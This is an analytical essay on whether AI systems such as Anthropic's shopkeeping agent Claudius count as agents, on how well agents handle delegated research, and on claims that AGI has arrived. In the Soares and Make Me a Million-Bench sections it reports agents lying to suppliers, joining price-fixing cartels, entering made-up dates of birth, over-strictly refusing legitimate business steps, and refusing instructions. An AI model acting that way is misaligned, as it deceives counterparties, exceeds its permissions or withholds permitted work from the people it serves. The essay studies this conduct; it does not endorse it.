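In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a causal test that defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler. The thermostat will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes the test. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The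 system stops adapting once training is over, so the agent is the system together with its training.

Language-model agents complicate this, because the growing prompt lets them adapt during a run even though their networks stay fixed. Claudius had ample chance to notice that discounts were losing money but didn't stop. Anthropic and Andon Labs noticed and changed the tools, the prompts and the model. Claudius together with its developers passes easily, as the thermostat does with its designers. By itself it passes only in part, because it adapted to some things, such as the sudden demand for metal cubes.

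Vending-Bench could provide a proper version of this test. Its customers normally buy less when prices go up. Testers could secretly reverse that rule and see whether an agent raised its prices. An agent like Fable 5.2, which recalled from the paper how the simulation calculates sales, would have to rely on its results instead of its memory.

### Agency in degrees

Claudius only partly passes some of these tests, which is a reason to treat agency as a matter of degree. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes a profile with five dimensions: how far a system pursues goals, how independent it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it plans over long periods, and whether it acts for reasons. Claudius would score moderately on independence, since it worked for days without instructions but needed people to stock the shelves and help it recover from mistakes. It could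 change prices directly, but it planned badly and lost track of its goal. By comparison, a thermostat affects the room very directly but scores almost nothing on the other four dimensions, while a competent human shopkeeper scores high on all five.

On Chai and Railton's graded account, Claudius had more agency than their robot vacuum cleaner in most respects, but it didn't always correct itself after a mistake, as a vacuum cleaner does by turning around when it hits a chair leg. For example, Claudius went back to offering discounts.

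A profile is more informative than a yes or no, but we can't learn from it how much of each dimension a system needs before we should call it an agent. Dung can reply that once we know the profile, there is little left to find out.

### Arguments against

Luciano Floridi accepts that systems like Claudius are agents but denies that they are intelligent. He requires an agent to interact with its surroundings, change its state without an outside trigger, and adapt its rules in response to what happens. Claudius meets these conditions reasonably well.

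In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier holds that something is an agent only if things can be "up to" it, a threshold that such systems may not reach. Whether Claudius gave away a tungsten cube depended on its network, its prompt and some chance in choosing each word. If that means the choice was not up to Claudius, we need to know why a person's choice, which depends on a brain, an upbringing and a situation, is different. This is the old problem of free will, and the shop provides no new evidence about it.

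In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), Perrier and Bennett argue that language model agents lack a stable identity. The models keep no memory of their own between steps, choose words partly by chance, and can behave differently when someone rephrases a request. The blue blazer is an obvious example, but the later phase of the shop raises the harder question of what Claudius was. It survived two changes of model if it was its name, role and notes, but if it was the model, Claudius and Seymour Cash were a single agent exchanging messages with itself overnight. This question hardly arises for a human shopkeeper, who has one body and one continuous memory.

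Still, a person who is confused for a night about who they are remains an agent. Instability is a better reason not to trust a system with a business than to deny that it is an agent. This reading fits Perrier and Bennett's practical advice that developers measure how stable these systems are before and during use.

Some definitions exclude Claudius however well it runs the shop. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, reserve full agency for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present means living things. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, so things can go well or badly for the bacterium itself. Claudius's prompt included a threat of bankruptcy, but nothing in the model would have decayed if the balance had reached zero. An agent that paid for its own computing out of its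 profits would be a little closer to a living thing, though it would still depend on people to make its chips.

Gardner and Baulin call the agency of language-model systems a "facade" and object that words like "belief" add nothing to the mathematics of the network. That may be true for an engineer studying the network, but someone deciding whether to put Claudius in charge of refunds would learn more from being told that it tries to please people than from the mathematics. The biological definition identifies something important about bacteria, but it is of little use in judging whether a system can run a shop.

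Others hold that agency is relational, belonging to the interaction between a model and the people around it rather than to the model itself. Much of what Claudius did fits this description. Customers started the trend for tungsten cubes, an employee suggested its service for advance orders, and Andon Labs did the physical work. But a human shopkeeper also depends on customers, suppliers and staff. The model also makes a measurable difference when everything else stays the same. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol earned $14,428, half as much again as GPT-5.6 Sol earned in the same simulation.

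David Abel and colleagues offer an explanation of why these arguments are so hard to settle. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), they argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices that the observer has to make first. They take four features that others have proposed as essential to agency, and argue that each depends on such choices:

- An agent is an individual, but we have to decide where it ends. Claudius could be the model, or the model with its notes and tools.
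- An agent is the source of its actions. The discounts came from Claudius if we start with its message, and from Anthropic's training if we start earlier.
- An agent has a goal, but almost anything has a goal under some description. A rock is excellent at staying where it is.
- An agent adapts, but we have to decide what counts as a change in its behaviour. Claudius's notes changed every day, while its network never did.

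Agency can depend on the frame of reference without being a matter of taste. The speed of a passenger on a train also depends on whether we measure it from the seat or from the platform, but people who agree on a frame get the same answer. Two people who disagree about whether Claudius is an agent should first check that they mean the same thing by "agent".

The table applies each definition to the shop and the two comparisons. Where a writer doesn't discuss a case, the verdict follows from the condition that writer states.

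| Account | What it requires | Thermostat | Claudius | Human shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Beliefs and desires predict it better than simpler descriptions do | Barely | Usually | Yes |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Acts on beliefs to satisfy desires | On some theories | Yes | Yes |
| Butlin | Has learnt from reward to act for later effects | No | Probably | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | Would act differently if its actions had different effects | Only with its designers | Partly | Yes |
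| Dung; Chai and Railton | Several abilities, each in degrees | Very little | Some | A great deal |
| Floridi | Interacts, works independently, adapts | No | Yes, without intelligence | Yes, with intelligence |
| Van Lier | Things can be up to it | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Perrier and Bennett | A stable identity | Not an issue | Not a normal agent | Yes |
| Gardner and Baulin | Produces and maintains itself | No | No | Yes |
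| Relational accounts | Agency lies in interactions | Only with its users | Only with staff and customers | Only with staff and customers |
| Abel and colleagues | A stated frame | Depends on frame | Depends on frame | Depends on frame |

### Facts and words

Some of the disagreements in the table are about facts. An experiment can show whether an agent would raise its prices if customers began to prefer expensive goods, and whether its notes guide what it does. Anthropic could largely settle Butlin's verdict by saying how it trained Claudius. Whether Claudius had conscious experiences is also a question of fact, but there is no agreed way to find out, so the verdicts of the theories that require consciousness remain open.

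Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all of this. Gardner and Baulin could accept every result that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite and still refuse to call Claudius an agent in the full sense, because it isn't alive. Floridi and van Lier both discuss systems that act without being much like people, but use different words for them. Dropping the word "agent" here and saying "it isn't alive" or "it changes its behaviour when its actions stop working" would save time.

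The choice of word can still have consequences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini care about beliefs and desires because, on several theories, anything that has them can be better or worse off, and we might then owe it something. A company that calls its software an agent may find it easier to blame the software for a loss. These consequences matter for deciding what we should do, but they aren't new evidence about what Claudius was.

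### Soares on wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the ability to do long tasks comes with a kind of wanting. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), he reasons that plans in a large and surprising world keep going wrong, so a system can finish a long task only if it notices each obstacle and finds another way to the same result. If it does this whatever gets in the way, Soares says that it "wants" the result in the behaviourist sense, without making any claim about its feelings. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it fetched apples from the pantry, loaded them and plugged itself in.

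The argument depends partly on Soares's definition of wanting as the ability to get round obstacles. It also makes the factual assumption that long tasks require this ability, but some don't. The system that made a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi met no surprises and only had to follow the rule and check each answer. Running a shop for a year is much closer to what Soares has in mind.

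Vending-Bench gives his claim some support. The early agents broke down when a delivery was a few hours late, and they scored badly. The best recent ones keep going all year and find new suppliers when the old ones close or charge too much. Some get round obstacles in ways nobody asked for. Claude Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. Its predecessor Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games against rival shops, and Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed one too.

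But an agent can pursue profit persistently without cheating. Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and the model earned far more than Opus 5.5, which averaged $9,235. Soares's claim is about whether an agent keeps returning to its target, so it doesn't predict what the agent is willing to do to reach that target.

It can also be hard to tell from behaviour what the target is. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent their own businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the first results, from December 2026. Three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, and all fifteen lost money:

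| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and turned paying customers away because it interpreted a delivery-time rule too strictly. Neon got past obstacles where the other two asked a human for help, twice by entering made-up dates of birth. By Soares's description, Neon seems to have wanted success the most. Yet Astra came first, and according to Andon Labs, Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. If that is right, Astra may have wanted profit as much as the others did and seen that most ways of pursuing it would lose money.

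One objection to Soares is that the user supplies the goal. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt sets the agent's main goal, which is to have as much money as possible at the end of the year. If the prompt asked for a loss, the same model would presumably try to lose money. On this view, the person who wrote the prompt is the one who wants something, and the model is only a very flexible tool.

Soares's definition can accommodate much of this objection. An employee also gets goals from an employer, and we still say that a shopkeeper who works for someone else wants the shop to succeed. An assigned goal can also lead an agent to invent price quotes, as long as the agent keeps pursuing it. The objection still matters because an employee also wants wages and free time, before and after the job, whereas an agent's interest in vending machines may end with the prompt. If it does, there is less reason to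 fear that the agent will resist when its user changes the goal.

But an agent's goals don't all come from its instructions. Claudius was supposed to make a profit, but it kept trying to please people. The Sonnet agent that wrote to the FBI repeatedly refused instructions to continue. Fable 5.2 wouldn't enter a false date of birth to help its business, calling it "a false statement about identity". Training seems to give these models tendencies that they bring to every job and that can override the goal in the prompt. To identify an agent's lasting goals, a tester would have to give it many different jobs and look for what it keeps doing when the instructions no longer call for it.

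## Research work delegated to agents

Researchers at AI companies already give agents many different jobs every day, and much of this work is unlike the tasks in METR's suite. Making a program run faster is a verifiable task, because a computer can time the program. Choosing which experiment to run next is a judgement task, because only people who know the field can tell whether the agent's suggestion is good. Agents have become far better at verifiable tasks. Company records of everyday work and several expert-graded tests help show whether agents have become better at research as a whole.

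### OpenAI's records of everyday work

OpenAI has published detailed figures about its own staff. The September 2026 report that announced an automated "research intern" also explains how OpenAI collects these figures. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI agent sorts the tasks that researchers give to coding agents by how long a person would probably take, and looks for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome remains uncertain, which probably removes more tasks that depend on judgement than tasks with verifiable results.

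OpenAI updated the method for a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human intervention 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded 35% of the time, up from 13%.

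In the September report, OpenAI found that researchers had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. The researcher might have supplied a single fact that the agent had no way of knowing, or a completely new approach. New employees also ask questions during a day's work, so to judge these rates fairly we would need to know how often they finish such tasks without asking any.

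Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The difference may be a poor measure of skill, because most training runs may have no problems. If three runs in four have none, an agent that always reports no problems will be right 75% of the time.

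OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not be the only reason the success rate rose from 23% to 46%. A similar rise could occur even if the agents never improved. If they always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, their overall success rate would be 25% when researchers delegated only coding, and 46% when monitoring made up 39% of the tasks. Researchers did use agents much more for monitoring between January and August, according to the September report. But they also delegated more high-level and longer work, which would tend to lower the success rate. The rise may therefore overstate or understate how much the agents improved.

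The figures, including the 46% success rate, also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they do not measure success at research as a whole. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what its agents write.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Suppose a researcher needs 15 minutes to check a result, and three hours to do the task if the agent has failed. At a 46% success rate, delegating takes the researcher 1 hour 52 minutes on average. This may help explain why, in a survey in OpenAI's November report, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. But if checking takes more than about 1 hour 23 minutes, delegating saves no time. Judgement tasks are often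 slow to check, so agents need a higher success rate on them to be equally useful.

### Naam's comparison with the time-horizon trend

These success rates look low next to a time horizon of about a working week. Naam compared the two, using OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. He used the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimated what METR's method would give for the same models by converting their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

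The converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. With *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam also estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the 80% horizon at about 12 minutes in OpenAI's everyday work and 9 minutes in Google's.

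Naam lists three objections from critics: the index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some delegated tasks may be impossible.

The conversion adds some error, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, one doubling corresponds to about four points. The margins of error for individual models are often three to five points wide, which could change a converted horizon by a factor of about two. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in METR's human times could also move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if both errors exaggerated the gap, correcting for them would only reduce a 33-fold difference to about sevenfold.

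Impossible tasks matter more, especially at an 80% success rate. A researcher might ask for a result that the data cannot provide, or forget to give the agent access to a file. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't do better than 80%, so a real agent's 80% horizon will be close to zero. If a tenth are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. By Ord's half-life rule, that share of impossible tasks cuts the 80% horizon roughly in half but reduces the 50% horizon by only about 15%.

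It is therefore worth making the comparison at 50% as well. The last two rows of this table come from fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, using three hours and six hours (roughly) as the typical lengths:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
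| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A 40-hour horizon is about 18 times the October estimate of 2 hours 13 minutes. Impossible tasks alone could account for that gap only if they made up nearly half of the tasks researchers delegated.

The choice between 50% and 80% also affects how fast progress seems. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, and the table shows almost no growth at that level between March and October. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's 3.6 months. All four horizons are rough estimates because each month has only two success rates, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. OpenAI's agents seem to succeed at many more of the longer tasks without having become much more reliable on short ones.

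METR times newcomers, so if OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an employee would take, the same task will count as shorter at OpenAI. If employees are six times as fast as newcomers, as in the log-in example, an 18-fold gap shrinks to threefold. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide part of their progress.

Naam says that Anthropic has not released comparable data. METR examined some of Anthropic's internal evidence in the autumn, but Anthropic required METR to redact the most compelling parts. Naam's results may therefore not apply to Anthropic, but OpenAI and Google are also leading developers, and the gap is large at both.

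The gap confirms that a company can't hand a week's work to a model just because the model has a time horizon of a week. But we can't use it to measure how much weaker agents are at judgement, because the tasks, the human times and the grading all differ. OpenAI could get a better estimate by giving some of its delegated tasks to METR's newcomers, timing them, and grading their work and the agents' in the same way.

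### Work that experts have to grade

METR found the same contrast when it tested new models. METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Much of the evidence came from a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely.

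Even in programming, an automatic check can miss much of what people care about. METR (2025) found that automatic scoring could miss problems with the formatting and general quality of agents' code.

In November 2026, METR added tasks without automatic checks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing a good test requires recognising what is worth measuring and foreseeing how the test might go wrong. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

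Those two seemingly conflicting verdicts could both be right if a competent proposal meets the bar but a useful design has to be one that METR would run. In that case, the models have improved quickly but still don't produce work that the experts want.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had used a similar test in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 partly on a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026). Such tests are harder to interpret than a timed competition because there is no independent way to tell which arguments are good. If the score depends on agreement with human raters, a model loses points whenever it disagrees with them, even if it is right. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

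Epoch AI graded six recent models on the kind of work its employees do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own work may not fix these problems.

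The results also show that models with similar benchmark averages can perform quite differently. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but when staff graded their work by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would do as well as that model about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it. With only 92 pairs, that could easily be bad luck, but there is no sign that the newer models were better at this.

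Another study suggests that agents can do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. These agents could test an idea by measuring the fault, whereas the models in *TASTE* had to recognise a good idea without trying it.

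### A proof from November 2026

Agents have proved mathematical conjectures that no person had managed to prove. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reports that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a version for the proof-checking program Lean was ready the next day. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

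We know more about what the AI and the people each did for a less famous result from the same month. Suppose a country wants to connect all its towns by cable as cheaply as possible, and knows what each possible link would cost. One simple method is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive, building each one unless its two towns are already connected. This gives the cheapest network, but sorting the links by price takes too long when there are very many of them. In 1995, researchers found a method whose average number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices. For decades, nobody knew whether a method without random choices could be as fast.

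Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method on 23 November. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had come up with all of the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the proof.

So the AI did what people usually consider the creative part. Earlier researchers had posed a precise question that many experts thought was worth answering. Khanna, Putterman and Song made sure the answer was right and turned it into something other people could follow, which is partly a matter of judgement.

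This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat what they have read. It fits more easily with Epoch's finding that they reuse old ideas in research tasks, because a system that produces mostly poor ideas can still find an excellent one if it can reliably recognise it. For example, if one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the system recognises every success, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts.

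A good idea is easy to miss without a reliable way to check it. Suppose one of 1,024 ideas is excellent, and a judge compares them in a knockout tournament with ten rounds. A judge who picks the better idea 60% of the time, like the best model in *TASTE*, will choose the excellent one in all ten rounds about 0.6% of the time. A judge with the estimated human rate of 77% will do so about 7% of the time, and a perfect proof checker always will. Real researchers don't choose ideas this way, and an excellent idea should be easier to recognise than a slightly better one. But the example shows how the same supply of ideas could solve famous problems in mathematics and produce no progress in a field without a quick test.

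The proofs also differ from OpenAI's records of delegated work in that we hear mostly about the successful attempts. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, was still unsolved in early December. To compare mathematics with delegated research fairly, we would need to know how many problems the companies' models tried and failed to solve.

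### Why the results are so uneven

Training is one possible cause. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the progress in coding and mathematics, but no program can check whether a research direction is the right choice, and it may take years to find out. The two results from safety research fit this explanation well, since the agents did better than experts at reducing measurable faults and worse at judging proposals.

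However, OpenAI's figures fit it less well. Agents succeeded at only a quarter of tasks involving code for running models, even though engineers can fairly easily check whether such code works and how fast it is.

That low rate may have more to do with missing context. Employees know how the company's systems fit together, which experiments have already failed and what their manager wants. Much of this is never written down. An agent that starts with a short request may write good code for the wrong system. The number of interventions on longer tasks also fits this explanation, if researchers mostly intervened to supply facts rather than to correct mistakes in reasoning.

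But Fable and Astra did the same tasks for Epoch, so a lack of context cannot by itself explain why their grades were so different. It also explains little about the philosophical arguments, where a reader should need little beyond the text, although a model could still lack the raters' knowledge of what philosophers have already said on a subject.

The remaining possibility is that the ability itself is narrow. On this view, models are extremely good at searching for something that meets a clear standard but have little general sense of what matters. Their preference for their own work and their trouble picking out the main findings support this. Their progress in designing tests counts against it, as do their scores on ARC-AGI-3, where they had to work out the goal of each game for themselves. (The games did still have a goal, and a player found out immediately whether a level was finished.)

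Training on checkable tasks could also cause narrow ability, so evidence for one explanation isn't always evidence against the other. Developers could try to distinguish them by changing the training. For example, they could train a model on experts' grades for test designs, then check whether it also got better at scoring philosophical arguments. If it improved at both, it probably had a fairly general capacity for judgement that earlier training had not developed. If it improved only at designing tests, developers might have to train each kind of judgement separately.

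To find out how much context matters, a company could give skilled newcomers the same short requests that its agents receive. If the newcomers failed about as often, the requests would be the main problem. The company could also give an agent the project's notes and several months of messages. The agent should then need far fewer interventions if it had only lacked context, but it might still pursue the wrong idea if its judgement was poor.

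The evidence so far is mixed on whether getting better at verifiable tasks also improves a model's judgement. METR's ratings of test designs rose within a year, but the newer models in Wang's trial were no better at comparing safety proposals. Neither result is conclusive, because METR's could come from training on similar work and Wang's test was small.

### Are human experts uneven too?

People's abilities are uneven too. A good mathematician may be bad at managing a team, and the human rate of 77% in *TASTE* suggests that experts often disagree about which research is promising. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that experts develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and they get good feedback on their judgements. A chess player quickly finds out whether a move was bad, but someone who funds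 research may never learn what the rejected proposals would have achieved. If people also learn best from clear feedback, a model's weakness at tasks without it isn't a strong reason to deny that the model is intelligent.

People's abilities usually come in more familiar combinations than agents' do. Someone who can solve a problem that has been open for decades can generally also tell a promising question from a dull one in the same field, because years of research require both. An agent may have the first ability without the second. Employees also keep learning at work. If an editor at Epoch explains why a report emphasised the wrong finding, its author will probably choose better next time, but a model will do so only if the harness saves the advice or developers use it in training.

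Giving all the tasks from METR, Epoch and *TASTE* to the same group of human researchers would show whether the people who do best on verifiable tasks also do best on judgement tasks. If they do, and the models' scores show no such pattern, then an employer can infer more about a person who has solved a hard technical problem than about an agent that has.

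## Checking the claim "This is AGI"

In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, announced that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. People use this term for AI that can match humans across most kinds of thinking, but they have never agreed on a definition. *2026: This is AGI*, Grady and Huang's essay, defines it as "the ability to figure things out" and calls long-horizon agents, which keep working at a task for a long time, "functionally AGI".

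They admit that they have no authority to propose a technical definition of AGI and that theirs won't settle any philosophical debates. They also say they are investors, so they gain if founders build companies on agents and customers pay for them. Sequoia's website promotes two of the companies the essay praises, Harvey and Ricursive Intelligence. This financial interest is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

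### Knowledge, reasoning and trying again

Grady and Huang argue that a person who can figure things out has some knowledge, can reason about it and can keep trying until something works. Language models got their knowledge from training on text, which led to ChatGPT in 2022. OpenAI's o1 added reasoning in late 2024, and around the end of 2025 coding agents added the ability to keep trying. Agents now have all three, so they can figure things out.

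But an agent can have the right ingredients without having enough of them. A beginner at chess knows something, reasons and tries again. The definition also doesn't specify which things an agent has to figure out. The essay mostly answers with a list of products that "function as" a lawyer, a recruiter, a mathematician and so on. Different companies make these products, each with its own software around a model, so the list is better evidence that models are useful in many trades than that any one system is general. By April, according to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*, Huang was listing the three ingredients as models, tools and harnesses, which gives engineers more of the credit.

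In the essay's main example, an agent completes a recruiting search in 31 minutes. A founder asks it to find someone to manage relations with outside programmers, who must be technical enough to impress senior engineers and also enjoy being on Twitter. The agent searches LinkedIn and finds hundreds of people with the right job title, but can't tell who is good. It then looks at conference talks on YouTube, checks the speakers' Twitter accounts, and finds about a dozen with real followings. It looks for those who have been posting less, because they may be losing interest in their jobs. That leaves three people. Two have obvious reasons not to move, so the agent drafts an e-mail to the third.

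An agent that did this would have changed its method when the first one failed, which is more than following a script. But Grady and Huang don't name the agent or say whether the woman replied, and the story may be only an illustration. Recruiting is a judgement task, and it can take months to find out whether someone was a good choice. People post less on Twitter for many reasons, and a founder who sees only one name can't tell whether the agent's guess ruled out a better candidate.

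### From half an hour to a century

Grady and Huang estimate that agents can work reliably for about 30 minutes. Using METR's older doubling time of seven months, they predict that agents will reliably complete tasks that take an expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037.

The arithmetic is roughly right. An eight-hour day is 16 times as long as half an hour, so reaching it takes four doublings, or 28 months, which gives May 2028. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 12 doublings, which gives the beginning of 2033, a year earlier than the essay's date. Reaching a century of such years takes 18.6 doublings, which gives late 2036.

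The word "reliably" is more of a problem. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, which was nearly five hours for the best model at the time. Half an hour is probably closer to that model's 80% horizon, so "reliably" would mean failing one task in five. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, argues that even the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR doesn't account for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Starting from 3 minutes instead of half an hour would delay all of the essay's dates by nearly two years.

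The assumed rate of growth matters even more. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 100 years in mid-2030. The reanalysis found that four growth curves fitted METR's data equally well but led to different forecasts. The horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 with steady exponential growth, or between mid-2028 and early 2032 with one kind of accelerating growth.

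So far, the essay looks too cautious about speed. By Naam's estimate, the best 80% horizon was already well over a working day in September 2026, but only minutes in OpenAI's everyday work. So the prediction for 2028 either came true early or is still far off, depending on the tasks. The original trend also covers only software and research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges, so it is no evidence about recruiting.

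Also, not all of the essay's century-long tasks are long in METR's sense. One is cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials. At an hour per trial, this would take one person about a century of working hours, but thousands of people could read the trials at the same time. Making the whole US tax code coherent is a better example, because a change to one rule can affect many others.

### A claim in Nature and two replies

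Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, where they argue that it does. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are now generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They reach this conclusion by asking for fair comparisons with people and warning against a bias towards human ways of thinking. The request for fair comparisons is reasonable. Nobody expects one person to be good at law, chess and plumbing before calling that person generally intelligent, so it would be unfair to demand this of a machine.

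*Turing cycles (2026)*, a reply from a philosophy blog, objects that Chen and colleagues move without justification from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which can mean very different things. A ten-year-old has general intelligence, because she can learn to read, play football and talk her way out of trouble. But many people use "AGI" for a system that could do most of the work adults are paid for, which nobody would expect of a ten-year-old. Evidence that a model has the kind of general intelligence a ten-year-old has could therefore mislead someone deciding whether to replace a legal department with it.

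Another objection is that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes and compare their outputs, even though engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text. But engineers can know what a network learnt to predict without knowing how it makes those predictions. Researchers trained both Manhattan taxi networks only to continue routes, yet one developed a much better street map than the other. The objection is still right that outputs alone can leave the process uncertain.

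### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, wanted a definition that people could test. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in people's test results. It gives them ten broad abilities, each worth ten points:

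| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests of long-term storage include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet the way someone explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on these tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide this weakness with "capability contortions", such as putting an entire codebase into the prompt because the model can't learn it.

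GPT-5 therefore meets one definition of AGI but not another, based on the same test results. Its scores in mathematics and writing support the claim if AGI means outperforming a well-educated adult on many intellectual tasks. But its overall score of 57 out of 100 falls well short if AGI means matching that adult's whole range of abilities.

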